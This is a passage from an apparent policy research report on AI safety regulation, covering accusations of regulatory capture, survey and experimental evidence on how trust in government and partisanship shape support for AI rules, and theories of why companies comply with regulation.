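New York's law shows how hard it is to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. According to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, the final version replaced mandatory safety duties with transparency requirements but restored a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million. The industry wanted a weaker law and campaigned for one, which meets part of the standard.

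An accuser would still have to show two things. The first is that the public lost something when the safety duties were removed. If the duties were too vague to enforce, it may have lost little. The second is that the industry's campaign plausibly caused the change, since the state could have wanted its law to match California's. Comparing successive drafts with the companies' letters, and finding out who proposed each edit, would help a great deal. Until someone does that, New York is a plausible but unproven case of capture.

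The hardest part of an accusation of capture is defining the public interest. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, including harm prevention, innovation, privacy and competitiveness. Someone who prioritizes harm prevention may see an edit as capture when someone who prioritizes innovation sees it as an improvement. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say first which goals the law should serve.

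### When companies disagree about a bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Anthropic had concluded, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), critics argued that the bill would fail to prevent harm and that it would stifle competition.

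The split is evidence against the idea that SB 1047 was a joint project of the incumbents, because most of them opposed it. The bill could still have helped one large company at the expense of others. Opposition from large companies also does not prove that a bill is good, because they would oppose a useless rule that cost them money as readily as a useful one.

A company's position on the clauses that bind it is more informative than its position on the whole bill. Self-interest easily explains why a developer would praise a bill in public and lobby in private to remove the penalties, but not why it would ask for stricter audits of its own models than its rivals face. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private, so an endorsement alone should not count for much.

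Disagreement among companies may also make capture less likely. An expert at a technical research organisation told Wei and colleagues that "industry consensus" was by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments tend to defer to it. When developers contradict one another, officials hear competing technical accounts and have a better chance of spotting self-serving ones.

### Repair or repeal

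Even if someone proved that companies had captured an AI rule, whether it should last would depend on how much good it still did. A testing rule might cost $40 million a year and, as first written, prevent $100 million of harm. If companies weakened it until it prevented only $50 million, the public would still gain $10 million a year. If it prevented only $30 million, the public would lose $10 million a year. Carpenter and Moss call the first case weak capture and the second strong capture. In both cases, restoring the original rule would be better than repealing the weakened one, if there were enough political support to restore it.

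A weak rule can also reduce safety. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study one company that builds a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this analysis, if the law sets minimum safety requirements badly, the first company can cut its own safety work and rely on what the law requires of the second, which may leave AI less safe overall than if there were no requirements. Better-designed rules make AI safer and leave both companies better off in the same analysis.

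In an interview with Wei and colleagues, a policy executive at a think tank worried that companies would get legislators to move requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. This would be a form of regulatory capture, and if the deployers' duties were badly designed, the law could look strict and still make AI less safe.

### The accusation as a weapon

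Accusing an industry of capturing its regulator can help to end a rule, whether or not the accusation is true. In *Framing disruption*, Adler (2021) describes how the idea that Boston's taxi and ride-hailing industry had captured its regulator helped to make deregulation seem legitimate, even to officials whose job was to regulate. Companies such as Uber, which had been competing with taxis without following the taxi rules, stood to benefit. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought AI companies might copy Uber by disrupting regulators until they "have to legalize us".

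Wei and colleagues doubt that some accusations in AI policy are sincere. One example they cite is the evidence that Andreessen Horowitz gave to a British parliamentary committee. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it gains if legislators believe that safety rules exist to protect the start-ups' larger rivals. Sacks also had an interest in the debate, since he wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Two months after Sacks accused Anthropic, President Trump signed an order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

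The accusers have an interest in the outcome, but they could still be right about capture. An accuser who wants to repair a rule should be able to name the clause that favours the industry and say what should replace it. West's complaint about thresholds meets this test, since a legislature could answer it by extending the rule to products already on sale. R Street's argument applies to almost any public safety rule that a large developer supports, so redrafting the rule would not answer it.

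The two sides can also strengthen each other unintentionally. A left-wing critic who says industry has captured an AI law usually wants a tougher one, but an opponent of all such laws can quote the critic to argue for repeal. Voters who hear the charge from both sides may conclude that nobody thinks the law is worth keeping.

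## Do people who distrust the regulator want fewer AI rules?

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly count against the claim that people who distrust a regulator support its rules less. The argument that distrust endangers AI rules starts from that claim. However, the surveys covered rules that would place no burden on respondents, and trust should matter least for such rules.

### Low trust and high demand

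In March and April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54% said they did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and lowest in the United States, at 31%, just below Japan and Hungary.

The word "responsibly" invites people to judge a government's motives as well as its ability, which may have lowered the American figure. When Pew asked that spring about regulating AI "effectively", 44% of Americans trusted their government to do so. In the Ipsos survey, people trusted companies slightly less than governments. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 48% of people trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data.

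If distrust reduced demand for rules, Americans should want them less than most other people do. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The table shows their results alongside the Ipsos figures.

| Country | Trust government to regulate AI responsibly | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) |
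|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 5.40 |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 5.54 |
| Brazil | 48% | 5.28 |
| Germany | 49% | 5.30 |
| South Africa | 55% | 5.07 |
| India | 65% | 4.77 |
| China | No figure | 5.59 |

In the six countries with both figures, demand for regulation was generally higher where trust was lower, with a correlation of about −0.9. Six countries are too few to prove much, and they also differ in wealth and many other ways. A comparison between countries also can't show whether the distrustful people in each country are the ones who want rules.

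### What Americans ask for

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports on a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. In it, 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% thought it had done about the right amount and 8% thought it had done too much. The share who said "too little" was 83% among people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country and 43% among those who expected a very positive effect.

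Someone who answers "too little" is both asking for rules and criticising the government. A 50-state survey reported by Stanford HAI came closer to separating people who think regulation is too lax from those who think it goes too far. In 2025, 41% of Americans expected federal AI regulation not to go far enough, 27% expected it to go too far, and about a third were unsure. In every state, more people worried about too little regulation than about too much. If people who think a regulator is lax want stricter rules, much of Americans' doubt about AI regulation could increase demand for it.

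In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about particular AI rules (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). About 89% supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share supported independent review before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a system it found to pose a risk.

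Many of the same people suspected the companies of trying to shape the rules in their own favor. When Verasight asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies and 9% said mainly to protect the public. Another 15% thought both motives counted equally, and 33% did not know. At least 32% of adults must therefore have supported mandatory disclosure while thinking the companies' own proposals were self-serving. The question covered only the companies' motives, so it does not show how people would react if they thought the government had given in to the companies.

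Support for government power was weaker when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety. On that question, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. So at least three in ten adults supported the power to block a risky system but did not say that the government should generally decide such disputes.

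### The seven-country experiment

Averages like these cannot show whether trusting and distrustful people want different things. Lundgren and Tallberg asked the same people about both trust and regulation. They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features are assigned at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice.

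A survey company recruited at least 2,000 adults in each country, 14,239 in all. They went through these steps:

1. They said how risky and how predictable they thought AI was, and whether it requires regulation.
2. They read a short account of the benefits and dangers of AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare.
3. They compared three pairs of proposals for regulating AI in that field. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.
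4. They did the same for the other two fields. The order of the fields was random.
5. They answered questions about their politics and about their confidence in their government and in technology companies.

Every proposal had a purpose (strengthening people's safety or strengthening innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international).

People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same purpose in roughly 43% of pairs. When one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, people chose safety about 61% of the time. The other two features, government authorship and international scope, each raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by only about 3 points.

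The results varied a good deal between countries. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and a negative number means people preferred technology firms.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 |
| United States | 17 | 3 |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 (not significant) |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 |
| India | 3 (not significant) | 2 (not significant) |
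| China | 1 (not significant) | 10 |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on economic growth. They also suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to private rules because their governments are less equipped to handle complex technology. If that is right, doubts about a government's competence can lead people to want a different rule-maker.

Lundgren and Tallberg compared individual respondents who were similar in age, education, income, country, perceived risk and several other respects. Those with high confidence in their government scored 0.12 points higher on the seven-point regulation question than those with low confidence. The margin of error runs from about −0.03 to 0.28, so the difference could be due to chance. By comparison, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity. Before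 any adjustment, the correlation between confidence in government and support for regulation was 0.06, the same as Devine's pooled estimate for trust and support for public spending. Trust may therefore have some effect on support for AI regulation, but a large effect is unlikely.

People with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred AI rules proposed by the government to rules proposed by technology firms. A distrustful person might therefore want AI rules but not want the government to write them. The experiment offered technology firms as the only alternative, so it cannot show how many distrustful people would have preferred another option, such as a panel of scientists.

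These findings about trust are less certain than the finding about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned the analysis of general support, and they asked about trust only after people had read 18 proposals, which may have influenced the answers. They also asked about confidence in the national government as a whole, which may differ from confidence in an AI regulator.

The experiment also gives little support to the economic theory that distrust of companies creates demand for rules. Confidence in technology companies did not significantly predict support for regulation, and the unadjusted correlation was slightly positive, at 0.04. This may be because "AI requires regulation" is a very broad statement, so someone who trusts the companies can agree with it while thinking of a rule that helps them innovate.

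### Trusting the government more than the companies

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults that asked about measures the companies would be less likely to welcome. One set of questions covered campaigns and regulation to slow AI development. Another covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient machines.

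The study found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI and bans, as the first view predicts, but only after adjusting for trust in AI companies and in AI itself. Without that adjustment, the index of trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). Answers to a simpler question about trusting governments correlated negatively with support for slowing AI (−0.28) and for bans (−0.20), so people who trusted governments more tended to want fewer restrictions.

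The results differ because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies and the technology. On the simpler question, trust in governments had a correlation of 0.68 with trust in AI companies. The table uses Bullock and colleagues' estimates to compare four hypothetical people with an otherwise similar person who has average trust. "Less" trust means one standard deviation below average, and the results are also in standard deviations.

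| Person | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts only the government less | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Trusts only AI companies less | +0.27 | +0.11 |
| Trusts only AI itself less | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Trusts all three less | +0.41 | +0.30 |

People who distrust the government but have average trust in companies want fewer restrictions, while people who distrust everyone want more. The second group is probably common, since the three kinds of trust are usually correlated. This fits Pitlik and Kouba's finding that it matters whether people trust companies more than the state. A company that wanted a rule repealed would therefore gain little by persuading people that the regulator is hopeless unless it also persuaded them to trust the company.

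The estimate for trust in government calls for some caution because the index averages one question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and someone can think a government is powerful without trusting it. For trust in companies, the causation could run the other way, since people who already want AI slowed down may distrust the firms that are speeding it up.

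Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, also found that people's views of AI can vary with which institutions they trust. They analysed 40,960 people's answers, from 24 countries, to a World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Trust in other people and confidence in business and social media went with favourable views of AI. In the same statistical model, people with more confidence in government than others in their country could view AI less favourably. Yet in several groups of respondents, a broader measure of faith in institutions' competence and honesty went with more favourable views.

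They offer two possible explanations for such mixed results. People who trust their institutions may welcome AI because they expect those institutions to manage it well, while people who distrust them may welcome it because they hope it will replace corrupt or biased officials. The survey had no questions about either reason, so it cannot test them, and it had none about rules. But people who hope AI will replace officials would have little reason to want those officials to regulate it, so distrust could well reduce the demand for rules among them.

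Flanders and Nungsari found that trust was a less reliable predictor than a person's general view of science. Believing that science and technology make the world better was by far the best predictor of thinking AI is good for humanity.

### Opinions that cost nothing

Hetherington's theory predicts that trust matters most when a policy requires people to sacrifice something. People sacrifice nothing by agreeing that "AI requires regulation", so the weak effect of trust in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey is consistent with the theory. Respondents rated almost any proposal generously. Even national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation averaged about 4.5 out of 7, above neutral.

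People's opinions can look different when a question names something they would have to give up. Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 21 countries for Google. Stanford HAI reports that 58% of respondents thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, while 41% thought it more important to protect affected industries through regulation. Germans chose innovation by 63% to 37%, although they had one of the strongest preferences for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. The two results need not conflict, since people can want protection from harm without wanting to protect industries from competition. But an opponent of an AI safety rule would presumably emphasize the medicines it might delay.

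Many of the opinions are also not very firm. Verasight's question about disclosure offered only four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", so people with no opinion had to pick a side or skip the question. When Verasight let people say they were unsure or knew too little, between 33% and 56% did so. The share was highest when it asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a particular model was safe. The 89% who support disclosure therefore probably include many people whom a good advertisement could sway.

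In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people chose the first proposal 56% of the time and the second 44% of the time, a gap of 12 points. When one proposal came from a government and the other from technology firms, people favored the government's by only about 5 points. The proposals appeared in random order, so the order effect does not distort the other results, but its size suggests that many people had no strong feelings about who wrote the rules.

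Lundgren and Tallberg argue that regulation in line with public preferences is more likely to survive politically. Neither their survey nor the others tested this, because none included a question about what people would do if someone tried to repeal a rule. Someone who "strongly supports" safety testing may never notice that it has ended. The people best placed to object may also care less about safety, since respondents who combined a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other people did.

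### An experiment with a costly rule

A better test would vary the regulator and the cost of the rule at random. Researchers could first measure how much each participant trusts several bodies, then wait a few weeks so that the questions do not influence what follows. Everyone would then read the same rule, which requires developers to test their most capable models before release. Three details would vary:

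- **Who drafted it:** a federal agency, a group of AI companies or independent scientists.
- **Who enforces it:** a federal agency, a state agency or private auditors.
- **What it costs the participant:** nothing, an extra $5 a month for an AI subscription, or a six-month wait for new models.

The wording of the rule has to stay the same. Otherwise, people who read that companies drafted it might assume it is weak, and the researchers would be measuring opinions of a different rule. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals gave no details of what the rules would require, and their introduction described the alternative to government regulation as self-regulation by technology firms. Their results therefore cannot separate dislike of company drafting from dislike of company enforcement.

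Participants would say whether they supported the rule. The researchers would then tell them that some legislators wanted to repeal it, and offer them the chance to write to their representative or donate part of their payment to a group defending the rule. Giving up a few dollars shows much less commitment than joining a political campaign, but it is better evidence of commitment than ticking a box. The competing views predict different results for this experiment.

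| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Rules need a trusted regulator | Support falls when people distrust the enforcer, and falls further as the cost rises |
| Distrust creates demand for rules | People who distrust companies support the rule even if they also distrust its enforcer |
| Organised interests decide | Few people do anything to save the rule, whoever enforces it |
| Distrust is often deserved | Support depends on evidence of how well the enforcer has done its job |

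Testing the last prediction would require another random detail, such as whether participants read a good or a bad inspection report about the enforcer.

The experiment would have to be large. If about 60% of people support the rule, researchers comparing just two enforcers would need about 1,500 people for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support. The more important question is whether the choice of enforcer matters more to distrustful people than to trusting ones. Detecting a five-point difference in the effect between those groups would take about 12,000 people in total, even if the sample were split equally between them. That is nearly as many as Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed in all seven countries.

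## Does the party in power change who accepts a rule?

Which Americans trust the government to regulate AI depends a good deal on who is president. The table shows how the parties reversed positions between 2024, when Joe Biden was in office, and February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term. The figures come from Pew surveys reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

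| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Distrust of the government rose by only 5 points overall because the parties moved in opposite directions. If the underlying trend was the same in both parties, and a change of president raises distrust in one party as much as it lowers it in the other, then the trend added 5.5 points in each party and the change of president moved each party by 14.5 points.

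The United States had no single AI regulator in either year, so people were probably judging the administration. Democrats do not seem to distrust regulators in general. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively in March 2025, but 54% trusted the European Union. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the US and about a third trusted the EU. Trump had been back in office for about two months, so his administration's AI record had had little time to change anyone's mind.

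Policy could still explain part of the reversal. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The Trump administration favoured deregulation, so Democrats with that worry had a reason to lose confidence regardless of the president's party. Policy does not as easily explain why Republicans who shared the worry would gain confidence, but the gains may have come from Republicans who feared too much regulation.

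Democrats also lost confidence in American AI companies, and Republicans gained it, even though the companies had not changed hands. Perhaps Democrats had come to see the companies as the president's allies. Some of the movement may also be partisan cheerleading, in which people give survey answers that support their side. CCCR (2026), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, found that even people's views of their own family finances flipped by party between the Biden and Trump presidencies. It attributed this partly to cheerleading and perhaps partly to real differences in how Trump's policies affected each party's supporters.

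Much of the distrust does not depend on which party is in power. Most Democrats lacked confidence in 2024, when a Democrat was president, and most Republicans lacked it in 2026 under a Republican. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, offers one reason in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026). She argues that both parties in Congress have long given in to the technology industry's money and its warnings about the economy. A voter who agrees with her has no reason to become more trusting after an election.

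### The same evidence under two presidents

Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, separated the effect of a president's name from the effect of his policies, which surveys taken before and after an election cannot do. They used a decision that two administrations had defended. Citrus greening is an incurable disease that has devastated Florida's orange groves. In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved spraying the trees with streptomycin, an antibiotic that doctors also use. Opponents went to court, and under Biden the agency defended its decision with the same evidence. The researchers could therefore truthfully attribute that evidence to either president.

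The experiment ran in the spring of 2024:

1. The researchers recruited 5,566 Democrats online and told them about the disease and the spraying.
2. They assigned 40% at random to a Trump version, 40% to a Biden version and 20% to a control group.
3. The Trump and Biden groups read the opponents' arguments and then the agency's defence. Only the president's name and photograph differed. The control group read neither side's case.
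4. Everyone gave their opinion of the spraying and decided how much of a $1 bonus to donate to a nonpartisan group that opposed it.
5. From three days later, participants who drank orange juice could take what looked like an unrelated survey about groceries, under another university's name. It measured how much cash they would give up for an $8 gift card that bought only orange juice or similar drinks.

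| Outcome | Biden version | Trump version |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the spraying | 28.6% | 21.1% |
| Share of the bonus donated to the opposing group | 34.3% | 39.4% |
| Average value placed on the gift card | $1.61 | $1.69 |

Trump's name cut support by about a quarter and raised donations by 15%. It also lowered trust in the agency's scientific evaluation by 0.37 standard deviations, although both groups had read the same science. The difference in gift card value could easily be due to chance. The evidence that occasional juice drinkers reacted more negatively than frequent ones was weak, and neither group's reaction was statistically significant on its own.

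On the researchers' index of support, people who read the opponents' case and a Biden-era defence scored 1.04 points lower than the control group, who read neither. Replacing Biden with Trump lowered the score by a further 1.21 points, so changing the president's name had about as large an effect as reading both sides of the dispute.

The EPA had permitted the spraying, so Democrats who distrusted the agency became more willing to ban it. This fits the idea that people who think a regulator is too lax want tougher rules. If an agency under Trump declared an AI model safe to release, Democrats might likewise demand stricter treatment of it. The experiment does not show how people respond when an agency run by the other party restricts something, and most AI safety rules are restrictions.

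The study included only Democrats because the researchers could not recruit enough Republicans on the same website, so the result may not hold for Republicans under a Democratic president. The study also can't show whether Democrats would react as strongly to a Republican other than Trump, whom this sample disliked intensely. Participants knew almost nothing about citrus greening beforehand, and the president's name may matter less on a subject where people already have opinions. The donations were real money, but the average difference was five cents.

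People who thought less of the agency's safety judgement still valued orange juice about as much as before. Someone who distrusts an AI regulator may likewise keep using a chatbot it has approved.

Making an agency independent might not hide its connection to the president. Burnitt and colleagues searched transcripts of three American news channels from 2009 to 2024 for segments that mentioned a regulation. Segments about agencies inside government departments named a presidential administration in 40% of cases, compared with 34% for independent agencies. In the experiment, naming the EPA instead of saying only "the relevant regulatory agency" made no difference.

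### How partisan voters are about AI safety

A rule can lose support because people distrust the other party's officials. It can also become a party symbol, like the Affordable Care Act, so that people oppose it no matter who enforces it. Surveys of voters are fairly reassuring about this second danger.

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that relied on voluntary action by AI developers. A few weeks later, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release (Fort Worth Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). In a University of Maryland survey, Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys show wider gaps on whether the government has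 done "too little" to regulate AI, and the widest on whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI better than Trump.

| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (June 2025) | 50% | 51% | 1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Support a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 75% | 77% | 2 | University of Maryland |
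| Support formal review of advanced models before release (2026) | 64% | 76% | 12 | Fort Worth Star-Telegram |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (June–July 2026) | 58% | 80% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump (February–March 2026) | 8% | 73% | 65 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The parties are closest on AI and on specific measures, and furthest apart when they are asked to judge the government or asked about two named politicians. Even the 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight policy areas. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

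Republican opinion has not simply followed the president. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Republicans in the spring and 58% in the summer said the government had done too little, although a change that small could be due to chance. Their opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 39% to 54% over the same months. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), Trump voters liked the administration's AI plans more than Harris voters did, but were still wary of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when warned that the United States might lose its lead over China as a result.

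The parties still differ in how strongly they support regulation. Verasight found that voters in both parties favoured some regulation, but Democrats, especially those who vote in primaries, wanted considerably more. A Republican who mildly supports testing may not object when a party leader decides to end it.

### What makes an AI bill partisan

Legislators who agree on the aim of a rule can still disagree about its details. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied laws passed in three states. About 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support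 giving government more AI expertise. That difference matters for durability because a party that accepts a testing rule but will not pay for people who understand the tests may leave the rule unenforced.

The laws show how the content of a bill can trigger a partisan vote:

- **Idaho, 2019:** a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first required proof that it was free of bias. Opponents disputed that bias was a problem. The sponsor dropped the requirement and kept public access to the software's workings, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.
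- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021:** both parties supported making employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.
- **Colorado, 2021 and 2022:** a bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote after industry and civil rights groups lined up against each other. A bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes a year later, after six academics had supported it.

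This evidence suggests that a rule requiring developers to disclose test results should divide the parties less than one regulating racial bias. However, only about 2% of those contacted responded to the survey, and both the survey and the laws predate the current dispute over frontier AI. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that some of the early agreement was on weak measures. Notification places little burden on a company, and the parties may split when someone proposes penalties.

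### Party leaders at the end of 2026

National leaders are further apart than voters, but neither party is united. Swartz notes that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have argued that regulation could make the country lose its lead in AI. Other Republicans want federal rules, including Senator Marsha Blackburn, who has released a large legislative proposal called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (Institute for Family Studies, 2026).

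Trump's position has moved back and forth. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted reports that he was considering government oversight of new models. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported in early November that he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Republican voters who take their cue from the president would have had trouble knowing which position to adopt.

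Democratic leaders mostly promise tougher oversight. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, calling the November results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". But Democrats who run states also want investment. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has courted data centres, though he has asked developers to supply their own energy or pay for new generation.

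In the 2026 midterms, Democrats took both chambers of Congress from the Republicans, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the result partly to voters' anxiety about AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) instead thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but he thinks the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely.

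The new Democratic majority will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. Passing a law is harder because Trump keeps the veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would still be four votes short of ending debate in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 more senators and 29 more representatives.

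Any AI safety statute in the next two years will need some Republican support. This makes a law less likely to pass but could help it last, since Congress is more likely to repeal laws that only one party supported. Hashim expects a bill on frontier models to pass early in 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it, which would make the law harder to portray as a Democratic project.

### The enforcer or the rule

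If Congress passes an AI safety law, Trump's appointees will enforce it. Democrats may then distrust the enforcement of a rule they wanted, and Republicans may trust the officials enforcing it even though many Republican leaders resisted the rule.

When people distrust a rule because the other party is enforcing it, cooperation and political support could weaken among roughly half the public at any time. But this distrust changes sides with the presidency, so neither party would have a lasting reason to repeal the rule. Opponents of a rule that has become a party symbol, however, still want to end it when they run the agency themselves.

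The evidence for distrust of the enforcer is much better. It includes Pew's reversal and a large randomised experiment, although the experiment was about oranges and covered only one party. The evidence that AI safety rules have already become party symbols is weak, since most Republicans still support reviewing models before release.

Burnitt and colleagues asked participants to guess how many Democrats supported the spraying. Those who read the Biden version guessed 52% on average, and those who read the Trump version guessed 34%. They had evidently inferred their party's position from the president's name. If the same agency head defends an AI rule on television for four years, viewers may come to see the rule as belonging to the party in power.

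No published experiment appears to have tested the same AI rule under different party labels. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* comes closest. It found that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. The statements differed in content as well as author, so the result could reflect either.

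A better experiment would vary the party that passed the rule separately from the party of the president enforcing it. The table shows the responses to expect from Republicans if only one of the two matters to them. Democrats should show the opposite pattern.

| Passed by | Enforced under | If only the enforcer matters | If only the rule's origin matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Democratic president | Lower support | Lower support |
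| Democrats | Republican president | Higher support | Lower support |
| Republicans | Democratic president | Lower support | Higher support |
| Republicans | Republican president | Higher support | Higher support |

Only the situations in the two middle rows can distinguish between the explanations. Existing surveys mostly describe situations like those in the first and last rows, or omit who passed the rule.

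The next change of party in the White House will provide another test if pollsters ask the same people, before and after, how much they trust the government to regulate AI and whether they want to keep a particular rule. If a Democrat takes office and Republicans trust the government less but still want to keep the rule, they distrust the enforcer rather than the rule. If they had already turned against the rule while a Republican was enforcing it, the rule has become a party symbol.

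## Do AI companies comply less when the regulator is distrusted?

The strictest AI safety rules bind companies, not citizens, so public distrust can reduce compliance with them only if it changes what managers decide. No published study appears to have measured whether it does. But researchers have studied for decades why businesses obey safety and environmental rules, and there is now a short record of how companies respond to AI rules. By December 2026, California's frontier AI law had been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission had been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models for four months.

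### Fines, reputation and duty

According to *Social License and Environment Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002), earlier researchers thought companies complied with regulations either to avoid legal penalties or because they took the regulations as a guide to what society expected of them. The paper adds the idea of a "social licence", the pressure on a company to avoid what the public or influential groups find unacceptable, whether or not the law forbids it. For example, neighbours may turn against a foul-smelling paper mill even if it meets every legal limit.

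A simple formula combines the financial reasons. A company that cares only about money should comply when

C < d × (s × F + R)

C is the cost of complying, d is the chance that a breach becomes known, s is the chance that the regulator then punishes it, and F is the fine. R is what the company loses when customers, staff and investors hear about the breach.

Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, tested such a model on Australian nursing homes. They interviewed 410 chief executives and compared their expectations about detection and punishment with the homes' compliance, both as the executives reported it and as officials recorded it. The expected chance of detection somewhat predicted compliance on both measures. Neither the expected chance of punishment nor its expected severity predicted compliance on either measure.

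If AI developers are similar, a bigger fine would achieve less than the formula implies. But the nursing homes were small organisations facing a narrow range of penalties, whereas a frontier developer has lawyers and accountants who can work out what a fine of 3% of sales would cost. An inspector can also walk through a nursing home and see how the residents are living, while an AI company runs its tests on its own computers.

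Research on social licence is encouraging for heavily watched industries. In *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. They found that stricter rules and growing political pressure had brought large environmental improvements over 30 years, and that many mills did more than the law required. Because the rules and the pressure increased together, we can't tell from these mills what public pressure would have achieved alone.

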